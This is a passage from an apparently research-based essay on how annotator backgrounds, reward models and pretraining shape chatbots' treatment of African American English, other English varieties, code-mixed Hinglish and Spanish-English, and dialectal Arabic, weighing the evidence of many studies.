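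Zhang and colleagues also commissioned a survey of nationally representative samples in the same five countries, totalling 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each, three of which were designed to express different values. For example, one answer to a user struggling with a loss might offer the support of faith, and another might say only that healing takes time. Choices varied widely within every country. A developer who hires one Italian annotator will therefore learn little about the wide range of preferences a hundred would show.

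The researchers also put the same prompts to 21 leading models in English, and nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy. They matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed. If a developer takes four answers from one model in the usual way, in 60% to 80% of cases none of them will express traditional values, or none will put security first. Better recruitment can't solve this problem, because an annotator who would have preferred such an answer has to choose from the others, and the label records that choice.

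To get more varied answers, the researchers asked one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" in a single reply. This raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The researchers then trained models to favour particular values, using a model to pick the preferred answers. Training on the usual candidate answers barely changed the models' behaviour, but models trained on the more varied ones beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

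The same thing can happen with language varieties. If both battery answers are in standard English, an AAE speaker's label can't show whether they would have liked an AAE answer, and recruiting more AAE speakers won't change that. A developer would first have to produce good answers in both varieties. The poor imitations in earlier experiments suggest this is not easy. Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment was designed to vary the answers in this way, so their data are much more informative about values than about grammar.

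### Models trained on one group's ratings

Differences between annotators affect users only if they change how the trained model behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested this by training separate models on different groups' ratings. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers on five scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training so that some would be objectionable.

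Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The differences are smaller than these percentages make them seem. The percentages come from a regression that models odds, so "44% more" most likely means 44% higher odds of giving a higher rating. If half of the white participants rated an answer above some point on the scale, about 59% of the Black participants would.

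The researchers then took equal numbers of ratings from two groups at a time and used DPO to train seven models on each set. GPT-4o mini scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White participants' ratings led to scores 4.7 points higher than training on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than models trained on men's. The differences were consistent across the seven models, so the annotators' backgrounds did have some effect on the trained models. Keeping every individual rating instead of taking a majority vote had a larger effect than any of these differences, reducing toxicity by a further 8 points.

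It is harder to say what the models learned from each group. Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on that quality. These participants may have been more lenient, and a model learns less about what to avoid when a rater approves of nearly everything. Asking raters to choose between two answers would remove this difference, because someone who would rate the answers 4 and 5 picks the same one as someone who would rate them 2 and 3. Group differences in leniency may therefore largely disappear from ordinary preference labels, while real differences in taste would remain.

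The scoring may also have affected the result. GPT-4o mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but neither GPT-4o mini nor the experts necessarily share Black participants' idea of emotional awareness. A model trained on those participants' ratings could have learned something they value and lost points for it. We can't tell whether this happened without asking Black users to judge the trained models.

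Annotators also disagreed within each group. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Within each group it was between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model trained on women's ratings learned an average that many of the women would have disputed.

### Why demographics predict individuals badly

Low agreement within groups suggests that a person's demographic traits won't predict their labels well. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Demographics* (2025) with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 to predict each annotator's label, using the same kind of output layer as a reward model. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education,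 or an ID number, or both.

For new texts labelled by annotators in the training data, the annotator's demographic traits improved the model's predictions a little, and the annotator's identification number improved them far more. Using both made no real difference compared with using the number alone. For annotators who were not in the training data, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

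Demographic traits helped the model predict labels from annotators it had seen in training, mainly because some combinations of traits were unique. If only one annotator in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, and the model learns her habits rather than those of Hispanic women in general.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) adds some evidence that an annotator's background has little effect on the label. Its roughly 23,000 annotations record which course of action people favoured in situations designed to reveal a character trait. The answers were consistent across the demographic groups in the sample. However, most participants lived in the United States or Britain, so the result is weak evidence about differences between countries.

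Differences between groups can still affect the reward, even when demographics barely help predict an individual's choice. Suppose 55% of one group prefers answer A and 55% of another prefers answer B. Knowing someone's group lets us guess their choice correctly 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. But a reward model trained on the first group's labels will score A higher, and one trained on the second group's labels will score B higher.

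An average over many items can also hide a few large disagreements. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of chatbot answers, AAE speakers and other annotators choose in the same proportions on 95 pairs. The other five depend on the meaning of habitual "be", and 80% of the AAE speakers pick the answer that interprets it correctly, compared with 30% of the others. Averaged over all 100 pairs, the groups differ by only 2.5 percentage points. But on those five pairs, a reward model trained on the AAE speakers' labels would score the correct answer about 1.4 higher than the alternative, while one trained on the others' labels would score it about 0.8 lower.

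The numbers are invented, but studies have found this pattern. John Rickford's experiment on "She been married" found a wide gap of this kind between Black and white participants. Political differences in the 2021 offensiveness ratings were also concentrated in certain posts. The coefficient linking conservative politics to ratings of racism was 0.21 across all the AAE posts and 0.47 for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier research found the strongest effects when the content concerned the annotator's own identity, as when LGBTQ annotators rate homophobic comments.

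Their experiment is therefore good evidence that filling quotas by age, race, gender and education won't make the labels represent everyone. It is weaker evidence about language varieties, because the four traits aren't measures of which varieties a person speaks. Many Black Americans don't speak AAE, and some AAE speakers aren't Black. For a pair that depends on habitual "be", a developer would learn more by asking annotators whether they grew up with AAE than by asking about their race.

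### Who taught chatbots to "delve"?

The best-known claim about annotators' backgrounds is the Guardian's suggestion that ChatGPT picked up "delve" from African workers. An American professor suggested something similar on LinkedIn, referring to Nigerian annotators' "linguistic quirks".

The word counts that Ugwuanyi took from online news make this explanation less likely, but they don't refute it. Alex Hern of the Guardian compared Nigerian business English with English in Britain and the United States, and Ugwuanyi gives no figures for that comparison. News writing may also differ from business letters. Ugwuanyi also points out that "delve" came only ninth in one list of ChatGPT's favourite words and thirty-sixth in another. The first list also includes "tapestry" and "captivate". Tracing "delve" to Nigeria would require either finding a Nigerian origin for these words too or explaining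 why they came from somewhere else.

Hern's explanation of how "delve" got into models' answers also depends on workers writing sample answers in their own English. But workers who give preference labels mostly choose between answers that a model has written, so they can promote "delve" only if the model already uses it. The workers may not feel free to use their own English anyway. Ugwuanyi cites a 2022 study in which annotators in six countries, including Nigeria and India, felt constrained by quality checks based on Western norms.

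The information OpenAI published about its early labellers doesn't point to Nigeria either. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, note that InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. They also give a good reason not to guess where later annotators came from based on a model's output. Starling, an openly available reward model, got its training labels from GPT-4 rather than from Americans, yet it ranks countries much as Americans do in Gallup polls, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll.

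Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether people who resemble the annotators prefer texts full of typical chatbot words. To find such words, they had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. Only one version had gone through preference training and other fine-tuning. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the untuned version's text and 51 times in the tuned version's. "Underscore" rose from 4 to 125.

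The researchers then had the tuned model write hundreds of short abstracts from the same notes. They chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one abstract containing many of the words the tuned model favours and one containing few. They discarded any abstract containing "delve" or 20 other notorious words, because readers might have reacted to the words' reputation. The experiment therefore tests chatbot vocabulary in general rather than "delve" itself.

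The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used. Nine in ten were from Africa, and their average age was 30. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs and picked the abstract they preferred overall. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or read too fast, 4,039 ratings remained, about half of the possible total. Participants preferred the abstract rich in chatbot words in 52.4% of these ratings. A reward model trained on them would give such abstracts a reward only about 0.1 higher, though later training can amplify a small advantage.

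Even this small preference is less certain than it looks. The main statistical test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave many of them and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also report a regression that allows for this, but it tests whether the share is above zero, so its very high significance doesn't show that the share is above 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% about one and a half standard errors above an even split. Researchers wouldn't normally call that significant.

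Participants chose the richer abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put readers off, as "delve" now does. They noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

Even if the preference is real, the participants' region may not be the cause. The experiment had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, and Juzek and Ward acknowledge that it can't separate region from dialect, age or the task itself. Most of the words chatbots overuse were becoming more common before chatbots arrived, so younger people everywhere may like them more. People who skim an unfamiliar medical abstract may also take a word like "underscore" as a sign of quality, wherever they grew up.

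To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give the same pairs to younger and older readers in Lagos and Leeds, and pay half of each group enough to read slowly. If the Leeds readers also favoured the richer abstracts when they skimmed, hiring annotators in Leeds instead of Lagos wouldn't remove the words, but giving annotators more time might.

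## How reward models and chatbots treat non-standard language

Researchers can measure how a finished reward model scores a dialect by giving it the same answer in two varieties and comparing the scores. Knowing who the annotators are doesn't tell them this. Mire and colleagues made this comparison for AAE with 17 openly available reward models.

Most of their material came from RewardBench. They removed examples containing code, because translating a program's keywords would break it, and kept 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They then translated everything into AAE using ten grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is", and ten rules that respell words to reflect pronunciation.

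One experiment tested whether reward models still scored the preferred answer higher when all the text was in African American English (AAE). Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%. All 17 models became less accurate, by between one and seven percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher when the text was in standard English, but when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher. A chatbot trained on many such scores would be less careful with AAE speakers, but a single example doesn't show how common such scores are.

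Another experiment compared a standard answer with an AAE version of the same answer. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, even when the prompt was in AAE. Mire and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's d, the average gap divided by a measure of how much the values vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The preference for standard English ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 for standard prompts and from 0.34 to 0.85 for AAE prompts. The AAE prompts barely weakened the preference, though they should have reversed it if the models rewarded answers for matching the user's variety. On this evidence, the battery answer with "is" would usually score higher, even though the user had left out the same word.

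### Dialect or bad translation?

The translated text is often odd, so the models may have been penalising the translation as well as the dialect. AAE speakers who checked the grammatical rules accepted at least 91.4% of the changes each rule made, but a long answer contains many changes. If ten changes each had an independent 91.4% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all ten were acceptable would be 41%. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the respelling 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness.

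The examples have the same problem. AAE speakers nearly always keep the "s" in "what's", so few of them would ask "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In another translated answer, "upload" became "uploat". A reward model that scores misspellings lower could penalise "uploat" even if AAE itself had no effect on its scores. AAE speakers dislike clumsy imitations of their dialect, so they might well agree with that penalty.

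Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which both versions came from people. The AAE came from tweets, other online sources and transcribed speech, and human translators produced the standard English versions. Six models favoured standard English, nine favoured AAE and two had no significant preference. The average preference across the models was close to zero, which suggests that reward models do not penalise AAE in every context.

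This test has its own weaknesses. Tweets aren't answers, and the researchers had to leave the prompt blank, which reward models aren't trained for. Five of the 17 models are also chatbots trained with DPO. Their score is a sum over all the words in a text, so it can depend on the text's length. Four of those five favoured AAE, including the three models with the strongest preference for it. Among the other 12 models, five favoured each variety and two showed no clear preference.

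Scores from a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles AAE are another reason to doubt the translations. The average probability was 0.39 for the human-written AAE but only 0.10 for the rule-translated answers, lower than the 0.19 for the standard English versions of the tweets. Some of the difference reflects subject and formality, since the classifier was trained on tweets and the answers come from chatbots. Still, the models most clearly penalized the text that looked least like natural AAE.

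Unnatural translation probably causes much of the penalty, though nobody knows how much. To test this, AAE speakers could rewrite a few hundred chatbot answers, and researchers could compare these with rule-translated versions and with standard answers containing an equal number of random misspellings. If the misspelled answers were penalised as much as the rule-translated ones, but the AAE speakers' versions were not, the audit would mainly have measured a penalty for errors.

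### When only the question changes

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten more recent reward models and found much smaller effects. The material was a set of 1,200 reasoning problems, each available in standard English and in AAE. Elle attached the same correct answer to both versions and calculated

gap = score(standard question, answer) − score(AAE question, same answer)

On programming problems, the ten models scored the answer an average of 0.43 higher after a question in standard English than after one in African American English (AAE). On logic and planning, they scored it higher after the AAE question, by 0.08 and 0.14 respectively. The mathematics gap, 0.04 in favour of standard English, wasn't significant, and Cohen's d didn't exceed 0.25 on any of the four tasks. Each model favoured standard English on some tasks and AAE on others.

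A gap like this can't by itself train a chatbot to avoid AAE, since lowering every answer's score equally doesn't change which answer scores highest. The wording of the question would matter if it lowered some answers' scores more than others, but Elle used only one answer per problem, so the experiment can't detect that.

| Study | What differs between the two versions | Who or what produced the AAE | Cohen's d |
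|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues | The answer to an AAE prompt | Rules | 0.34 to 0.85 in favour of standard English |
| Mire and colleagues | A whole text with no prompt | People | From 0.34 in favour of standard English to 0.65 in favour of AAE |
| Elle | The question, with the same answer | People | At most 0.25 in either direction |

The two studies are compatible because a reward model's scores can barely change with the dialect of a question and still be much higher for answers in standard English. The comparison between answers matters more for the battery example, and the strong evidence on that comparison comes from rule-translated text.

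Elle also had the models score single words and word fragments as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Fragments that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than fragments that appeared only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This counts against the idea that reward models give lower scores to dialect words wherever they occur. It shows little else, because the two lists don't match in meaning, and a word like "Calculate" is a strange answer in any dialect.

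### Where the preference comes from

Some of the labels used to train these reward models came from GPT-4 rather than from people. Mire and colleagues list UltraFeedback among the training data, and Ryan and colleagues note that GPT-4 supplied the feedback in that dataset. An audit of these models therefore partly measures GPT-4's preferences, and any bias it finds may not come only from human annotators.

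The annotators may also have had little AAE to judge. Mire and colleagues sampled up to 30,000 entries from each public dataset they could identify and ran the same classifier on them, finding that the text was consistently unlike AAE. If annotators never saw answers in AAE, the reward model's treatment of AAE must come from something other than their rejecting such answers, such as labels that penalise typing errors or the language model that the developer started from.

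AAE is also rare in pretraining data, making up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets (*Dialect vs Demographics*, 2026). One reason is that developers often discard web pages that contain words on a blocklist. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues note in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2026) that this disproportionately removes non-standard varieties of English.

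Elle measured how well nine models that had only been through pretraining could predict the text of reasoning problems. All nine did worse on the versions in African American English (AAE). Their loss was 0.56 higher on average, which means that the typical probability they gave the correct next word or fragment was about 43% lower. Chat versions of the models were also 3.1 percentage points less accurate at answering the AAE problems. Random misspellings lowered their accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so unfamiliar spelling alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

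*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a similar test with real tweets. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models gave a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole test, all six favoured the standard continuation, and grammatical features of AAE triggered this preference more strongly than other features did. Adding a "dialect direction" to the model's internal activity while it ran weakened the preference more than prompting or light fine-tuning did, and required no new preference labels.

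A reward model can inherit preferences from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer. A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

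The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models, changing only the starting model and the data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. They needed about 100,000 pairs to remove most of it, and even then models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two. The experiment concerned words for achievement and relationships, not dialect. But if dialect preferences behave similarly, a developer could replace every annotator and still get a reward model that favours standard English, especially if few of the pairs contain AAE.

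After pretraining a model, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers before preference training. Ryan and colleagues found that this fine-tuning widened the gap in how well models understood different varieties of English. They tested models on transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. Before fine-tuning, the models guessed about 5% to 8% of the words correctly, whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. Fine-tuning raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerian players and 15.2 for Indian players. Across the models, the gap between varieties grew from about one point to as much as 17.1. Later preference training had a much smaller effect.

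These figures don't rule out pretraining as a cause. A model that fails more than nine times out of ten can't show much of a gap, so fine-tuning may have exposed differences that were already there. The test measured understanding, and a model that understands Nigerian English perfectly could still give lower scores to answers written in it.

There is fairly good evidence that pretraining influences the preference, though the evidence is indirect for dialect. The evidence that human labels cause the preference is weaker, mainly because the audits tested finished models. Elle trained no models either, so that study can't show when a preference arose.

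### Prejudice that human feedback leaves in place

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and three colleagues adapted the matched-guise test to language models. They gave a model a text in AAE or standard English, followed by words such as "He is", and measured the probability of various adjectives. For a trait t, the calculation is

association(t) = average of log [P(t after the AAE text) / P(t after the standard text)]

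A positive number means that the model links the trait more strongly with AAE. Hofmann's team called this prejudice covert because the prompt never mentions race. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, the models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt named them, but made negative associations when only the dialect hinted at race. The contrast was especially sharp in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

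This might mean that human feedback masks a model's prejudice without removing it. But GPT-4 differs from older models in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of feedback. To isolate it, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 and Mistral on preference data and measured the associations before and after. They tried three training methods on Llama 3, including DPO, and several datasets.

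None of this changed the covert associations much, though the associations with named racial groups shifted more easily. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on example answers first, the later preference training had even less effect. They also used GPT-3.5 to translate about 75,000 preference examples into AAE, in case the model had too little exposure to the dialect. Associations moved slightly towards AAE, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

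When tweets in African American English (AAE) and standard English had the same meaning, Llama 3 linked AAE with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. The models also linked AAE with less prestigious jobs. This link was clearest when the AAE and standard English tweets were about different subjects, so the subject matter may account for some of it.

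The study is good evidence that ordinary preference training doesn't remove covert prejudice. It doesn't rule out that other preference training could, because the data covered general helpfulness and safety and the researchers adjusted only a small set of weights. Meta's chat version of Llama 3, which had much more training, came closer to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike. But it linked nearly all the traits with standard English, so the researchers thought one bias had replaced another.

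Models show bias against other dialects too. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested judgements about housing using AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and found bias linked to both race and prestige. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that models associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and made decisions that reflected those associations. Naming the dialect produced more bias than using it, the reverse of what Hofmann's team found for race. Perhaps developers have trained models not to disparage Black people but have paid little attention to bias against speakers of German dialects.

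All these tests measure opinions about a speaker, while a reward model scores an answer. A model that links AAE with low-status jobs might plausibly also score medical or legal advice written in AAE as less expert, but these experiments don't test that.

### Models as judges of dialect

The same caution applies to language models that developers use as judges. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated people based on tweets that expressed the same thing in AAE and standard English. The models showed more dialect bias when they were given both tweets together than when they were given one at a time.

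Preference labelling normally puts two answers side by side, so a judge model may be most biased in the standard format. A developer could instead have the model score each answer separately and then compare the scores. Whether this would help with chatbot answers is uncertain, because rating an author's character is a different task from deciding which answer is more useful. There is little direct evidence on how judge models score the same advice in two dialects.

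### How ChatGPT replied to ten Englishes

Chatbots' writing shows a preference for standard English, whatever the source of that preference. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to reply to about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. The messages were letters, texts and social media posts by speakers of each variety. The researchers chose ten distinctive features of each variety and counted how often they occurred in the messages and in the replies.

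Replies to messages in standard American English contained 78% as many features of that variety as the messages did, and replies to standard British English contained 72% as many. The figure was 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian English and 10% for Kenyan English. It was between 2% and 4% for Irish, Scottish, Singaporean, Jamaican and African American English. The feature that remained was often a single word or phrase the model repeated from the message, such as "nyama choma", a Kenyan dish of grilled meat.

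Comparing 78% with 3% is somewhat unfair because the American features include the "-s" in "that helps", which standard English requires in any such sentence, while AAE speakers can choose whether to leave out "is". Spelling is a fairer comparison. British spelling appeared in 45% of the standard British messages but only about 5% of the replies, while American spelling rose from 4% to 33%. So the model defaulted to American English in particular, even over another standard variety.

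Many dialect speakers would choose a reply in standard English, so such a reply isn't necessarily bad. Fleisig and colleagues therefore asked native speakers of each variety to rate replies on five-point scales. They rated GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to the eight non-standard varieties as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than its replies to the two standard ones. They also rated the model's understanding of the messages 9% lower. (Smith and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later reported these four figures as 22%, 16%, 12% and 10% for the same study.) However, the raters found the replies to non-standard varieties 10% more respectful.

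These percentages compare average ratings. If the standard replies scored 1.6 for demeaning content, for instance, "25% more" would mean 2.0, still near the harmless end of the scale. Each variety also had its own messages and raters, and Jamaicans and Americans may use a scale differently. AAE was an exception on stereotyping, because replies to it were rated no worse than replies to the standard varieties. This surprised the researchers, who wondered whether OpenAI had made a special effort with AAE.

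Telling the model to match the writer's style didn't solve the problem. GPT-3.5 seemed to understand the messages 6% less well when it imitated their style, and its replies became 9% more stereotyping. GPT-4's imitations scored 10% higher than GPT-3.5's for understanding and were warmer, but they were 18% more stereotyping. A rater from Singapore called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply "slightly cringeworthy". The study tested GPT-4 only when it was imitating. Both models are several generations old, so the figures don't describe current chatbots.

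### Polishing other people's English

When users ask a chatbot to improve their writing, it can change the variety of English they use. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, gave five small open models 1,490 emails, posts and news texts, including some in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. One instruction was to make the text more professional and grammatically correct. "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", a normal request in an Indian office, became "Please complete the task & respond promptly".

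On average, the models erased 10.26% of the local features in each text. This headline figure probably understates the effect, because the 1,490 texts contained only 624 such features and the average seems to include many texts that had none. Counted by feature instead of by text, the removal rate was 53.1% when the models were told to make the text more professional. They removed 71.5% of politeness markers such as "kindly" and "respected sir", 56.3% of grammatical features such as "discuss about", and 37.1% of local words such as "prepone".

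An instruction to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average loss per text by 29%. Qwen3-8B removed the fewest features of the five models, but its rewrites were the furthest from the original meaning, so a low rate of erasure doesn't guarantee a good edit. The researchers measured all this automatically and didn't ask any speakers whether they minded the changes. Someone in Pune might want "do the needful" removed from an email to Toronto but not from one to a colleague in the same office, and the instruction didn't specify the reader.

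Polishing can also remove things that standard English allows. *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) examined essays by people learning English, including one arguing for a smoking ban. The AI's version kept the argument but removed the questions to the reader and the writer's open personal stance. Such questions are grammatical, and a good editor might well have kept them. Their removal has more to do with a taste for impersonal prose than with correctness.

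AI suggestions affect people's writing even when they haven't asked for help. In the experiment behind *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Indian and American participants wrote short essays, some of them with automatic suggestions for the next words. According to *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), which summarises the results, the suggestions raised the similarity between Indian and American essays from 0.48 to 0.54, and nearly all of the change was in the Indian participants' writing.

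Correcting mistakes doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups. The convergence also remained in essays that didn't mention Indian foods, festivals or public figures. The change is modest, and accepting a suggestion is less work than typing, so this doesn't show that the Indian participants preferred the American style. But a developer who treated accepted suggestions as votes would record such a preference.

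### Chatbot words in human speech

People may also start using a chatbot's vocabulary in their own speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) analysed over a million hours of recordings and found that words ChatGPT favours became more common in spontaneous speech after its release in November 2022. The study treats the release as a natural experiment, comparing speech before and after a sudden change that affected many people at once.

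The timing suggests that ChatGPT influenced how people speak, and the amount of speech makes a chance result unlikely. How the words spread is less clear. Some speakers may have picked them up directly from ChatGPT, and others from colleagues or from articles that a chatbot had helped to write. Many of the words were also already becoming more popular, as Juzek and Ward found for the vocabulary that chatbots overuse, so not every later increase is due to AI.

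If chatbots do change how people talk, preference labels are circular in the same way as data on recent usage. An annotator who starts in 2026 may like "underscore" or "nuanced" partly because several years of chatbot prose have made these words sound normal.

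## Code-mixed speech and languages with two norms

An instruction to reward the standard variety is clear only if there is one standard and people speak something close to it. A user in Delhi who types "Mere phone ki battery itni fast kyun drain ho rahi hai?" could get an answer in Hindi, English or Hinglish. Hindi and English each have a standard, but Hinglish, which mixes them, has no official grammar or agreed spelling. Arabic does have a standard, which Cairo's schools teach and its newspapers use, but nobody grows up speaking it.

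These cases are common. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), a test of the economic advice that chatbots give Indians, cites an estimate that about 60% of posts by Hindi speakers on X are in Hinglish. It also reports that by December 2025 India had become ChatGPT's largest market, with 73 million daily users.

### The grammar of mixing

Bilinguals follow patterns when they switch languages, though people who disapprove of code-mixing often blame laziness or a forgotten word. The linguist Shana Poplack studied Puerto Ricans in New York and proposed in 1980 that speakers switch where the word order of the two languages matches, so that the switch breaks neither language's rules. Linguists call this the equivalence constraint. Poplack also found that mainly the more fluent bilinguals switched in the middle of a sentence.

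Hindi and English both put "I think that" before the clause it introduces, so a Hinglish speaker can say "Mujhe lagta hai ki your phone is running too many apps", switching to English after "ki" ("that"). But English puts "on" before "the table", while Hindi puts "par" after "mez". Hinglish speakers don't say "Mera phone on mez hai" ("My phone is on the table"), which breaks the Hindi order.

The constraint is too strict if it applies to every single word. It would rule out "drain ho rahi hai", where an English verb comes before its Hindi auxiliaries, because English puts the auxiliary first, as in "is draining". Poplack answers that a lone English word in a Hindi sentence is usually a borrowing, not a switch. The linguist Carol Myers-Scotton proposed that one language, the matrix language, supplies the grammatical frame and the other supplies words and phrases to fill it. In the battery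 question the matrix language is Hindi, so "drain" takes the place of a Hindi verb. On either account, Hinglish has mistakes of its own, and a reward model should score "on mez" lower than "drain ho rahi hai".

Bilinguals can usually recognise natural mixing. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, collected mixed sentences in 11 language pairs, none of which included Hindi, and moved the switch in each sentence by translating a word next to it. One German speaker had tweeted "And I said maybe etwas leiser singen" ("sing a bit more quietly"), and the altered version had "a little" instead of "etwas". Bilingual students then picked the sentence that a real person had produced. The German-English participants were right 76% to 85% of the time. Teufel checked 100 of the sentence pairs and found that about a quarter of the usable ones contained an error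 that gave the altered sentence away, so these figures may be a little high.

A mixed sentence can also be natural because it breaks a rule of one of its languages. Spanish nouns have a gender, as in "el tenedor" (the fork) and "la cuchara" (the spoon). When bilinguals put an English noun into a Spanish sentence, they often use the masculine "el" even if the Spanish word is feminine, so "el spoon" is common, but they don't say "la fork". In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (Geckt, Fricke and Wintner, 2025), about 50 Spanish-English bilinguals in the United States exchanged directions on a map with each version of a GPT-4 chatbot.

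| The chatbot wrote | Enjoyment (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Spanish only | 86.0 |
| "el spoon" | 84.1 |
| "el fork" and "la spoon", keeping the Spanish gender | 77.9 |
| "la fork" | 74.7 |

Participants enjoyed the last two versions significantly less than the Spanish-only one. With "el spoon" they found the instructions easier to understand and reproduced the routes more accurately.

A Spanish teacher who accepted the English noun would correct "el spoon" to "la spoon". The experiment doesn't quite show that this correction makes the chatbot worse, because the version with "la spoon" replaced masculine as well as feminine nouns with English ones and so mixed the languages more. But participants had no trouble with "el spoon".

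### A standard that nobody grows up speaking

In 1959 the American linguist Charles Ferguson used the term diglossia for communities that use two varieties of a language for different purposes. People learn the "high" variety at school and use it for books, news and sermons. They learn the "low" variety at home and use it in conversation. Ferguson's examples were Arabic, Greek, German in Switzerland, and French and Creole in Haiti.

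The high variety of Arabic is now Modern Standard Arabic. An Egyptian with the battery problem might ask "Leh battariyyet el-mobile btekhlas bsor'a?", but the formal version is "Limadha tanfad battariyyat al-hatif bisur'a?" The words for "why", "phone" and "run out" all differ.

Modern Standard Arabic has no native speakers, so the sensible preference for experts who are native speakers of the variety they judge can't be applied to it. Everyone who judges it learned it from teachers and books, which leaves little independent basis for disputing the teachers' judgements. Each dialect has millions of native speakers but few reference books. Chat falls between Ferguson's two categories because it is both writing and conversation. Many Arabs text in dialect, sometimes in Latin letters with numerals for sounds that English lacks.

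Asking speakers which variety they want may not settle which one a model should use. Ferguson reported that educated Arabs often insisted they never used the low variety, although they used it constantly. An annotator with the same belief might reject an answer in Egyptian Arabic even if it were written just as they would text it to a friend.

Chatbots tend to answer dialect prompts in the standard language. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) reports that the model, which was built mainly for Arabic, reliably understood prompts in several dialects but usually replied in Modern Standard Arabic or a formal hybrid. It answered casual Egyptian questions in polite, fluent standard Arabic, and some questions in less familiar dialects in English. The evaluation counts this as a fault, but some users may disagree, since the German dialect speakers surveyed in 2023 were much keener on tools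 that understood dialect than on tools that answered in it.

Models also understand some varieties of a language better than others. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested models on the same multiple-choice questions in English, Modern Standard Arabic and five Arabic dialects. Every model that could handle Arabic did worse in the dialects than in Modern Standard Arabic. Command R7B Arabic, for example, answered 67.4% of the questions correctly in English, 57.7% in Modern Standard Arabic and an average of 52.7% in the dialects. Bilingual users who want a correct answer therefore have a reason to ask in English.

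The training text seems to matter here, as it does for African American English. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026), Jais 2, whose training data included a large amount of dialect, produced more clearly dialectal translations than general models. EuroLLM, a multilingual model, tended to drift towards standard Arabic or mix varieties.

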